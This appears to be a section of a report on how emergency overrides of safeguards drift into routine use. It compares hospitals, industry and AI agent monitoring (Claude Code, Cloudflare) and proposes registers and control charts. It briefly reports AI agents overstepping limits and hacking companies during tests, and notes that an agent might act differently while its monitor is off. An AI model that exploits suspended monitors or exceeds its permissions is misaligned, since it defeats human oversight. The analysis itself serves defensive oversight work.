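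For *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), Hystad surveyed users and administrators of Norwegian hospital records and drew reports from a hospital's database. He found that staff still needed to use exceptions extensively to keep patients safe, and that nobody systematically followed up the long logs. The improvements he reports include better-fitting rules and an exception mechanism that is easier to use. Making exceptions easier would help doctors who need immediate access, but it would also further reduce the pressure to fix the rules.

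A hospital can also make exceptions rarer by weakening the normal rule. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's auditor general, found that in mental health and addiction care, two hospital trusts set no time limit on staff's normal access to a patient's records after the patient had left. Staff could keep opening those records without giving a reason, so the trusts would do well in an audit that only counted exceptions.

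Hystad notes that hospitals, unlike most safety-critical systems, allow access when in doubt because a missing record could kill a patient. This gives them a particular reason to tolerate frequent exceptions. A safeguard that contains a powerful AI agent should usually refuse when in doubt, so the Norwegian rates are no guide to how often an AI company should suspend one. The evidence on unread logs and meaningless reasons applies much better to AI companies.

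### The medication cabinet at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a patient due for a scan. The hospital's computerised drug cabinets normally released only drugs that a pharmacist had approved for the patient. Vaught searched for the brand name and found nothing, because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, which gave her access to a wider stock. She took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, and Murphey died the next day.

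Prosecutors presented the override as part of a reckless series of acts. There was no emergency, and Vaught had also missed warnings, including one on the vial. Vaught accepted responsibility for the error but told the state nursing board that overriding was an everyday practice at the hospital. She said Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to get around delays while it introduced a new records system, and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. A hospital medication safety officer testified at her trial that the cabinets had technical problems that year, but that staff had resolved them weeks before the death.

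These accounts are compatible. If the hospital had repaired the cabinets but never told nurses to stop overriding, they could have continued out of habit. Counting the unit's overrides before and after the repair would have largely settled how routine they were, but the public argument relied mainly on testimony. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge gave her three years' probation. The verdict doesn't resolve the dispute, because it covered the whole sequence of errors.

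The case also shows how a routine override can keep a scope that only an emergency would justify. Vaught wanted one sedative, and the override gave her access to a paralysing drug as well. An override this broad poses little risk if people use it once a year, but if they use it every day, someone will eventually make an ordinary mistake with it.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Some of the best figures on how people stop attending to AI safeguards come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. It originally asked the user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. The figures show what happens once a check has become a nuisance, although approving a request is ordinary use of a safeguard and people who turn the requests off are rarely facing an emergency.

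Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent. The company doesn't say whether it measured both figures the same way, so the difference may not be a real increase.

Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic has stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment on code that wasn't their own, so they had less to lose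 than an engineer on a live system. That may explain why so few refused overall, but it doesn't readily explain why the rate was lower later in a session.

Many users have also changed their settings so that the agent asks less often. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had a rule so broad that it allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. When a person changes a setting to get through a busy afternoon, the change stays in effect afterwards without any further decision.

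Anthropic said it offered an automatic mode because people needed something between approving every action and having no protection. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users couldn't start a large task and walk away under the default setting, so some developers bypassed the checks. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August, arguing that manual review had become habitual and that the classifier was safer than a typical user. At one customer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers hated watching over the approval prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous to allow.

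This repairs the normal route, and according to Anthropic's figures it worked. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. An earlier version did less well on 52 actions where Claude had overstepped in real sessions, missing 17 per cent of them. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let the agent run for longer. It also recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes themselves. Auto mode compares well with users who have stopped paying attention, but someone who still reads every command carefully might lose protection by switching.

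Auto mode suspends the broadest advance approvals, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it. A user who wants to do something the classifier always blocks, such as sending secrets outside the company, has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. If that happens often, people could get into the habit of bypassing the new check, as they did with the old one.

### Capability tests with safeguards off

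A planned exemption can spread much as an emergency override does, and later users can also point to its official approval. Suppose a company lets one team switch off a model's safety filters for a two-week test of its hacking ability. Another team copies the configuration because it is ready to use. A third uses it to save time in training. Nobody approved these later uses, but each team can say it is running a configuration the company has allowed.

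An exemption can also become broader than its reason justifies. A capability test requires turning off the filters, but not a monitor that only watches and raises alerts, because the monitor doesn't stop the model from showing what it can do. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Claude models which hacked three companies during Anthropic's tests were running without either the safety monitoring or the classifiers that protect public versions. OpenAI had likewise left safeguards off in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Public accounts don't show whether either company chose such a broad exemption deliberately or widened it gradually.

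Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters that AI companies have often used models internally without safeguards and that this may have contributed to recent incidents, though he didn't identify a specific case. His remarks are a reason to ask each company when it first approved an exemption, for which tests, and which teams use it now, but they don't show that any exemption has spread.

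### Four mechanisms of drift in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues make the broadest argument that such drift is already under way. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and contend that all of them now operate together in the leading AI companies:

- **Production pressure.** Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so people who want to delay a release have to justify the delay.
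- **False assurance from past success.** When a company releases a model and no catastrophe follows, it takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests were good enough.
- **Structural secrecy.** Work is divided between teams, so a warning may never reach anyone with the authority to act on it. Nobody has to conceal it.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the American regulator.

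The case for structural secrecy looks strongest. Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on safety researchers who resigned and criticised their employers, but the Hugging Face incident is more direct evidence. One OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board.

Their fourth mechanism fits less well, because oversight can erode only if it was once stronger, and they describe AI governance as embryonic. Outside assessors had more access to OpenAI in November 2026 than in July, though critics thought it far too little. A company that has always certified itself may be dangerous, but its oversight hasn't eroded.

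False assurance is plausible when models do no visible harm, but OpenAI paused training after both the July break-in and the September breach. Normalisation in Vaughan's sense depends on departures that appear to turn out well, which these plainly did not. Smaller departures don't get the same attention, so the pauses don't rule out drift in ordinary work.

Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no proof of drift. Resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with it, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They add that AI companies are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, although they doubt that awareness is enough.

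The timing of policy changes has been proposed as a partial test of whether companies are learning or drifting. Policies should change after new information about safety if companies are learning, and loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are drifting. Researchers could check this against published revisions, but the two kinds of event can coincide, since a rival's new model may both put pressure on a company and provide new evidence about what such models do.

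### Drift or adaptation

People who depart from a rule may understand the work better than those who wrote the rule. Norwegian clinicians who opened records through exceptions were often compensating for rules that didn't fit patient care, and following those rules strictly could have harmed patients. Critics can fairly object that the idea of drift treats the written rule as safe and every departure from it as deterioration.

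Experienced users of Claude Code may be an example of sound adaptation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each step, but watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be better supervision than approving requests by reflex. But people also interrupt to give ordinary feedback, so the figures don't show that they would catch a dangerous action in time.

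Reviewers can ask three questions to tell adaptation from drift.

| Question | Sign of adaptation | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| What led people to change the practice? | New evidence about the risk | A deadline, or a run of uses in which nothing went wrong |
| Do people still refuse the bypass in a bad case? | Yes, including in a test with a planted danger | Rarely, and less often as they grow used to it |
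| Could the organisation write the practice down as a rule with limits? | Yes, and the people who would bear the harm would accept it | No, or only by leaving out when and why people do it |

The last question matters most, because even a sensible departure from the written rule is dangerous while it stays informal. Other teams still rely on the rule, as the helicopter case showed. Once the organisation openly adopts the practice, those teams can adjust to it, and someone has to set its limits.

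In Claude Code, manual approval fails the planted-danger test. Auto mode does better on all three questions because Anthropic tested it before making it the default and published its limits. The engineer in Anthropic's customer account is also somewhat selective, using auto mode for all his own coding but going back to approving each step when he reviews work that affects other teams.

Suppose the engineers in the patching case have also stopped waiting for approval before the agent restarts a single server. The company could test that practice, limit it to one server at a time and write it into the ordinary rules. It couldn't do the same for the monthly patching. The rule would have to let the agent change anything on any server for two hours without a check, on the grounds that the monitor is slow and the maintenance window is short. Customers with data on those servers would be unlikely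 to accept it.

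## Detecting and limiting routine use

A reviewer who examines overrides one at a time may find each one reasonable and never notice that they have become routine. Seeing the pattern requires comparing cases in an override register, a single list of every override in the organisation. Each entry summarises one override record and adds the reviewers' verdict and whether anyone has fixed the cause.

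### Patterns in the register

The patterns below suggest that people have begun using emergency overrides for convenience. Each pattern can also have an innocent explanation, so finding one is only a reason to review the individual records.

| Pattern | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| The override rate rises | People accept weaker reasons than before | The safeguard has started to block more harmless work |
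| A few people make most of the overrides | A personal or team habit | They work most of the night shifts |
| Overrides cluster before deadlines | The schedule depends on the bypass | Releases cause genuine faults |
| Reasons are vague or identical | People believe that nobody reads them | The same fault keeps recurring |
| Safeguards return late | People no longer notice that protection is off | Emergencies last longer than the time limit allows |
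| No incident matches the override | There was no emergency | The override prevented the incident, or staff logged it elsewhere |

An override with no matching incident is an especially useful sign of routine use because it comes from comparing two separate records. An engineer who suspends a monitor to meet a deadline can write a convincing reason, but the incident log will probably show no outage or intrusion at that time. Reviewers should also look for incidents in which nobody used an available override, since one may have been needed. Finally, they should compare the override register with the software's own log of settings changes. If a safeguard was turned off and the register has no entry, somebody bypassed it without recording it.

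A fair comparison of individuals' override counts accounts for how often each person was on duty. Suppose six engineers share night duty and one of them made ten of the team's 24 overrides. Ten is well above an equal share of four, but if that engineer worked half of the nights, the expected number is 12.

Hospitals have faced this problem for years with computerised drug cabinets like the one at Vanderbilt. The US-based Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) observes that staff often treat the override as a routine step instead of a risky one. Its guidance for 2024 and 2025 advises hospitals to limit which drugs staff can remove by override and to require a medication order before any removal. Hospitals should also monitor overrides and periodically review the list of drugs available this way. Reviewers should look at who uses the override and cases where someone took more than one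 dose. For an AI system, the equivalent of an extra dose is a suspension that covers more servers than the emergency involved.

ISMP adds that hospitals often skip this review or do it badly, and that important findings may never reach nursing managers. A register therefore needs a named reader, a fixed date for reading it, and a manager who must respond. The advice on overrides dates from 2016, and the 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* still lists the problem among those that continue to cause harm despite repeated warnings.

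### Cloudflare's AI code reviewer

Cloudflare has published one of the few override counts for an AI safeguard. Up to seven specialised AI agents examine each merge request (a proposed change to the company's code), and a coordinating agent approves or blocks it. If a human reviewer writes "break glass" in a comment, the system approves the change whatever the agents have found. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, engineers used this override 288 times across 48,095 merge requests, or 0.6 per cent.

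A company with this many cases can use a control chart, a graph with limits that help to separate ordinary variation from a change worth investigating. Cloudflare describes the period as 30 days, which gives an average of about 1,603 requests and 9.6 overrides a day. If every request has the same small probability *p* of an override, the standard deviation of the daily count is

√(n × p × (1 − p))

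where *n* is the number of requests that day. With 1,603 requests and a probability of 0.006, this is about 3.1. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 9.6 + 3 × 3.1 = 18.9. A day with 19 or more overrides therefore merits an inquiry. Chance alone would produce such a day about once in 200.

This calculation assumes overrides are equally likely every day, which is almost certainly false because most programmers work from Monday to Friday. If all 288 overrides fell on 22 working days, the average would be 13.1 a day. A limit of 19 would then give a false alarm on about one working day in 14, and the proper limit would be 24. Cloudflare could avoid this problem by calculating each day's limit from that day's number of requests. On a quiet day with 500 requests, for example, nine overrides would be enough to trigger an inquiry.

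The calculation also assumes that overrides are independent. If the AI model's supplier has an outage, twenty engineers may use the emergency override in one morning for the same reason. The count would exceed the limit and be worth reviewing, but it would not show that the engineers had become careless.

A daily limit is poor at detecting gradual growth, because the count has to double before it reaches 19 and use may grow much more slowly than that. Monthly totals are more sensitive. If the normal monthly total is 288, its standard deviation is about 17, so a total of 339, only 18 per cent above normal, would exceed the limit.

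Even the monthly chart can only detect a change from the starting period. If engineers were already using the comment for convenience in March, that use would be included in the baseline. If a company recalculated its limits every year from the latest data, the limits would rise with any gradual increase in overrides. The company should set the baseline from a period whose overrides reviewers have examined, and change it only when they can explain why the normal level has moved.

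### Why a low rate can mislead

Cloudflare is proudest of the low override rate among the figures it reports for the system. It writes that engineers "only needed to" break glass 288 times, but it published no breakdown by reason, user or team, so outsiders can't tell how many of those overrides were necessary. All of them could have been urgent repairs, or one team could have used the comment before every release.

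The override rate also depends on whether the company counts all merge requests or only blocked ones. Most merge requests give engineers no reason to overrule the AI, because the system approves them. Critical findings block a request, and the AI reviewers recorded 7,425 of them during the month. The number of blocked requests was probably lower, since one request can have several critical findings and the system repeats any unfixed ones in later reviews. If the system blocked 3,000 requests and engineers made all 288 overrides on those, they would have overruled nearly 10 per cent of the blocks, compared with 0.6 per cent of all merge requests.

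Break-glass comments may also record only some of the times engineers overruled the AI. If a developer replies "won't fix" to a finding, the AI treats the finding as resolved. Such a reply is ordinary disagreement, not an emergency override, but a register that omits these replies could miss people switching between the two.

The system detects a break-glass comment before the review starts. This lets engineers get a repair through when the AI itself is broken, but it can leave reviewers without the AI's findings on the code. A company could instead approve the change at once and let the AI finish its review afterwards. If the AI finds nothing serious in most of these changes, engineers are probably bypassing a slow or faulty check. If it finds real security holes, the overrides are more dangerous than one would guess from their number.

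A low override rate doesn't show that the overrides were justified. Drug Topics reports that staff at one health system overrode the drug cabinets in only 0.78 per cent of cases in the first quarter of its 2022 financial year, but the health system could link only 32.5 per cent of those overrides to a medication order. Some of the rest may have had orders that nobody linked, so the figure doesn't prove misuse, but reviewers would lack the evidence they'd want first for about two-thirds of the overrides. The health system set separate goals of keeping overrides below 1 per cent and raising the linked share to 75 per cent.

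A lack of harm is not reassuring either. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory studied 583 reported events involving overrides in 2013 and 2014 and found that more than three-quarters reached the patient but only two caused harm. An organisation that reviewed overrides only after an injury would have learned almost nothing from the other 581 events.

It would help to know what override rate is acceptable, but hospitals have not agreed on one even after decades of using automated dispensing cabinets. *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, by Said, Joosub and colleagues, notes that there is no national standard. A single standard for AI safeguards would make even less sense, because a code reviewer and a monitor on a hacking test differ far more than two drug cabinets do.

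### Organisations with few overrides

A company that has four overrides a year can't use a daily count, and even an annual count provides little information. If the true average stays at four, chance alone will produce eight or more overrides in about one year in 20. A company whose annual total doubled would therefore have some reason for concern but no firm evidence that the average had risen.

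A chart of the time between events makes better use of so few cases. Staff plot the number of days since the previous override each time a new one occurs, so they don't have to wait until the end of the year. If overrides happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability that the next one comes within *t* days is

1 − e^(−t/m)

where *m* is the average gap and *e* is about 2.718. With four overrides a year, the average gap is 91 days. There is then about a 10 per cent chance that the next override will come within ten days, so one short gap means little. Several in a row mean more. The chance that three more overrides will follow a given one within 30 days is only about 0.5 per cent, close to the false-alarm rate of the daily limit calculated for Cloudflare.

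Long gaps between overrides also need attention. At this rate, the chance of a year without one is about 2 per cent. The safeguard may have improved, but people may also have stopped recording overrides or become afraid to make them.

The chart can't replace full reviews, because a company with only four overrides a year might need years of data to establish that its rate has doubled. With so few cases, the company can examine every one, including what the AI system did and whether a safer option existed. A single review can also find something the chart can't show, such as that an engineer suspended a monitor because they had a train to catch.

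### Bypass management in industry

Chemical plants and refineries depend on safety instrumented systems, which combine sensors, control logic and equipment such as valves to prevent accidents automatically. One might close a filling line when a tank is nearly full, for example. Staff sometimes have to bypass part of a system to repair a sensor or start up the plant. They first need to confirm that the sensor is faulty, because the tank may really be about to overflow. Engineers who want to suspend an AI monitor should likewise check whether it has broken down or has detected a real problem.

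Industrial practice combines four controls on bypasses. Instrumentation Tools, an engineering website, recommends reviewing and approving a bypass before it begins, adding compensating measures where needed, and displaying and tracking every active bypass and auditing bypass use. The fourth control is a time limit. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the international standard IEC 61511, which requires compensating measures while the system is disabled and operating limits that include the duration. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis supports those measures.

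Most AI companies could easily add a display of active bypasses. A register that people read once a month can show that monitors are often restored late, but it can't alert anyone while a monitor is still off. In the patching case, a warning on every engineer's screen that the monitor was still off might have prompted someone to restore it long before 09:00.

Engineers can also estimate how much protection a bypass costs. They rate a safety system by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it won't act when the plant needs it. If that probability is *p* while the system is in service, and staff bypass it for a fraction *f* of the time, the overall probability is

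p × (1 − f) + f

When *p* and *f* are small, this is close to *p* + *f*. Suppose a system has a 0.01 probability of failing when needed, and staff bypass it for 88 hours a year, which is 1 per cent of the time. The overall probability doubles to about 0.02, unless a compensating measure offsets some of the increase.

The formula assumes that danger is equally likely at any moment, which is often wrong for AI safeguards. The company in the patching case ended up suspending the monitor for two hours every month, or 24 hours a year. The formula would put the chance that the monitor misses a dangerous action at about 0.013, up from 0.01. But the agent changes the most servers during those hours. If half of its dangerous actions happen then, the monitor misses all of that half and 1 per cent of the rest, so the true figure is about 0.505, roughly 40 times the formula's estimate.

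The company can correct for this by replacing the fraction of time the monitor is suspended with the fraction of dangerous actions that occur during suspensions. Nobody knows the second fraction in advance, but the share of high-risk commands the agent runs while the monitor is off is a reasonable substitute.

Other problems with the arithmetic are harder to correct, so the industrial controls transfer to AI systems better than the arithmetic does. The starting figure of 0.01 makes sense for a well-tested valve that sticks more or less at random. But an AI monitor may miss one type of action every time, and its failure rate can change whenever the company updates the monitor or the agent. An agent might also behave differently if it can tell that the monitor is off, or create a password during the suspension and use it after the monitor returns.

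### Operator workarounds at nuclear plants

US nuclear inspectors look for habits that operators develop around faulty equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection procedure *Operator Workarounds* (2002) defines a workaround as something operators do to compensate for a degraded condition that complicates the running of the plant. For example, an operator might open a valve by hand because its automatic control is unreliable. Under the procedure, inspectors were to consider the combined effect of all workarounds twice a year. Extra manual tasks that may be harmless individually could together overwhelm an operator during an accident.

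The procedure also warned that a plant may adopt a workaround as a permanent solution and then stop tracking it. This is a serious weakness of any override register. Once the company in the patching case puts the monthly suspension into its maintenance schedule, engineers may stop reporting it as an override. The recorded override rate would then fall even though the monitor was off just as often. Every recurring suspension should stay in the register until someone repairs the safeguard or the organisation deliberately changes the ordinary rule.

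In the current version of the inspection programme, NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) similarly includes workarounds in a twice-yearly review of trends. It suggests that inspectors look for signs that a plant has come to accept a long-standing defect, such as relaxed acceptance criteria, smaller safety margins or repeated repair orders. An AI company can relax its criteria by raising the score at which a monitor sends an alert. People would then override the monitor less often because it would send fewer alerts, so the register should also list changes to the safeguards.

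These procedures show what experienced inspectors consider worth checking, but not how many accidents the checks prevent. The NRC also relaxed them in December 2016 by deleting a requirement that inspectors examine at least one case involving workarounds, according to the revision history of its *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments*. The same document still says that plants should quickly resolve any arrangement in which people do by hand what equipment should do automatically. That would apply to an engineer who watches an agent's commands because the monitor is down.

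### Remedies and their side effects

Repairing the normal route is the best remedy because it removes the reason for the bypass. *Implement strategies to improve dispensing safety* recommends that hospitals use override reports to find out what prevents pharmacists from reviewing drugs in time, and then fix it. Engineers at Cloudflare often cancelled reviews by the company's AI reviewer because the model looked frozen while it was still working. The company added a message every 30 seconds to show that the model was still running, which almost entirely solved the problem. The median review now takes less than four minutes, so engineers have less reason to avoid reviews.

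A company can make a safeguard convenient by weakening it. Cloudflare deliberately favours approval, and a request with a single warning can go through. That may be sensible for ordinary code but not for a more dangerous system. After any change made for convenience, the company should test the safeguard as carefully as it would after a suspension.

Automatic expiry is nearly as valuable because it limits the damage when people forget to restore a safeguard. But a safeguard that returns in the middle of an emergency can stop essential work, and engineers who have experienced this may always choose the longest time available. The software should warn them while there is still time to get an extension approved. Expiry also doesn't limit how often people suspend a safeguard. Fifty 90-minute suspensions leave a monitor off for a total of 75 hours, even if each one ends on time. Reviewers should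 look for suspensions that follow one another closely, since these may amount to a single long suspension.

A second approver can stop a poor decision before it does harm, which is the reasoning behind Britive's advice to have different people request and approve access. But waiting for approval causes delay, especially at night. Approvers can also become less attentive, as users of Claude Code did with permission prompts. An organisation can check for this by occasionally sending approvers a request that they should refuse. It should let a responder act alone if nobody answers within a few minutes, as long as the system immediately alerts someone else. Even that delay is usually unjustified for a precautionary stop.

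Requiring staff to give a reason for each override helps only if someone reads the reasons. Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Establishing and Managing an ADM Override Compliance System* describes a hospital where one nurse explained an override with "Sent to pharmacy. I'm about to go home." That answer is honest and points to a problem at the end of shifts. The hospital treats every typed reason as non-compliant until a reviewer finds it valid. This catches poor reasons, but it could encourage staff to choose an approved reason from the menu even when it doesn't fit. Requiring an incident number as well would make an invented emergency easier to detect, though some people would open an incident just to get the number.

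Quotas are a poor way to limit emergency overrides. If a team may suspend a monitor only three times a month, a fourth emergency is no less dangerous than the first three. People may also switch to workarounds that nobody counts. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory lists several ways staff took drugs from a cabinet without using the override. Some opened the cabinet with a function meant for checking stock, and others took extra drugs while it was open for another patient. A fixed number works better as a trigger, so that the fourth override in a month goes ahead but automatically leads to a wider review.

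Drills make justified overrides faster and can reveal that the emergency switch doesn't work. But people who practise a bypass every week may come to see it as ordinary, and a drill on a live system can leave the safeguard off. Teams should also practise restoring the safeguard, and some drills should present situations where the right decision is to leave it on. Teams should record drills separately in the register so that they don't inflate the override rate.

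Publishing override counts lets colleagues and outsiders ask questions. Cloudflare's figures made the calculations above possible. But once managers treat a low count as success, staff have a reason to report fewer overrides or call them something else. Companies may also fear that a plaintiff will quote the count, as California did with OpenAI's count of incidents. A count is more informative and harder to manipulate if the company also publishes the number of times the safeguard was triggered, the share of overrides that reviewers found justified, and the number of missed overrides they found.

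A company will usually need several of these remedies, and it should speed up the monitor and add an automatic expiry before it adds a second approver and a longer form. Adding the approver and the form while the monitor is still slow makes the bypass harder to use without reducing the need for it, so improvised bypasses become more likely. Starting with the monitor and the expiry would leave approvers fewer overrides to consider, and they could give each one more attention. Cloudflare reports that it revised its general break-glass procedures and added measures against drift after worldwide outages in November and December 2025, but it is too early to say whether these changes will prevent routine use.

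### Why the target should not be zero

A target of no overrides, which managers may be tempted to set, would be reasonable only if safeguards never failed and AI systems never needed stopping. On the earlier figures for the patching case, the first 90 minutes of the suspension had an expected net benefit of 130,000 pounds. A company that faced four such emergencies in a year and refused every override to meet its target would lose an expected 520,000 pounds.

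The target would also make the register less reliable as evidence. An engineer who must explain why the team missed its goal has a reason to leave the override out, and people who already feared using a stop would have another reason to hesitate. A zero in the register could then mean that there were no emergencies, that nobody acted in them, or that nobody recorded what they did. NRC's 2026 procedure similarly notes that at nuclear plants, a lack of reported problems in one part of the organisation may mean that staff aren't reporting small ones.

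A company can reasonably aim to have no unrecorded overrides and no safeguards left off past their time limit without an approved extension. It can also set a deadline for repairing any fault that has caused two overrides. These goals still allow an engineer to suspend a monitor when an intruder is in the network.
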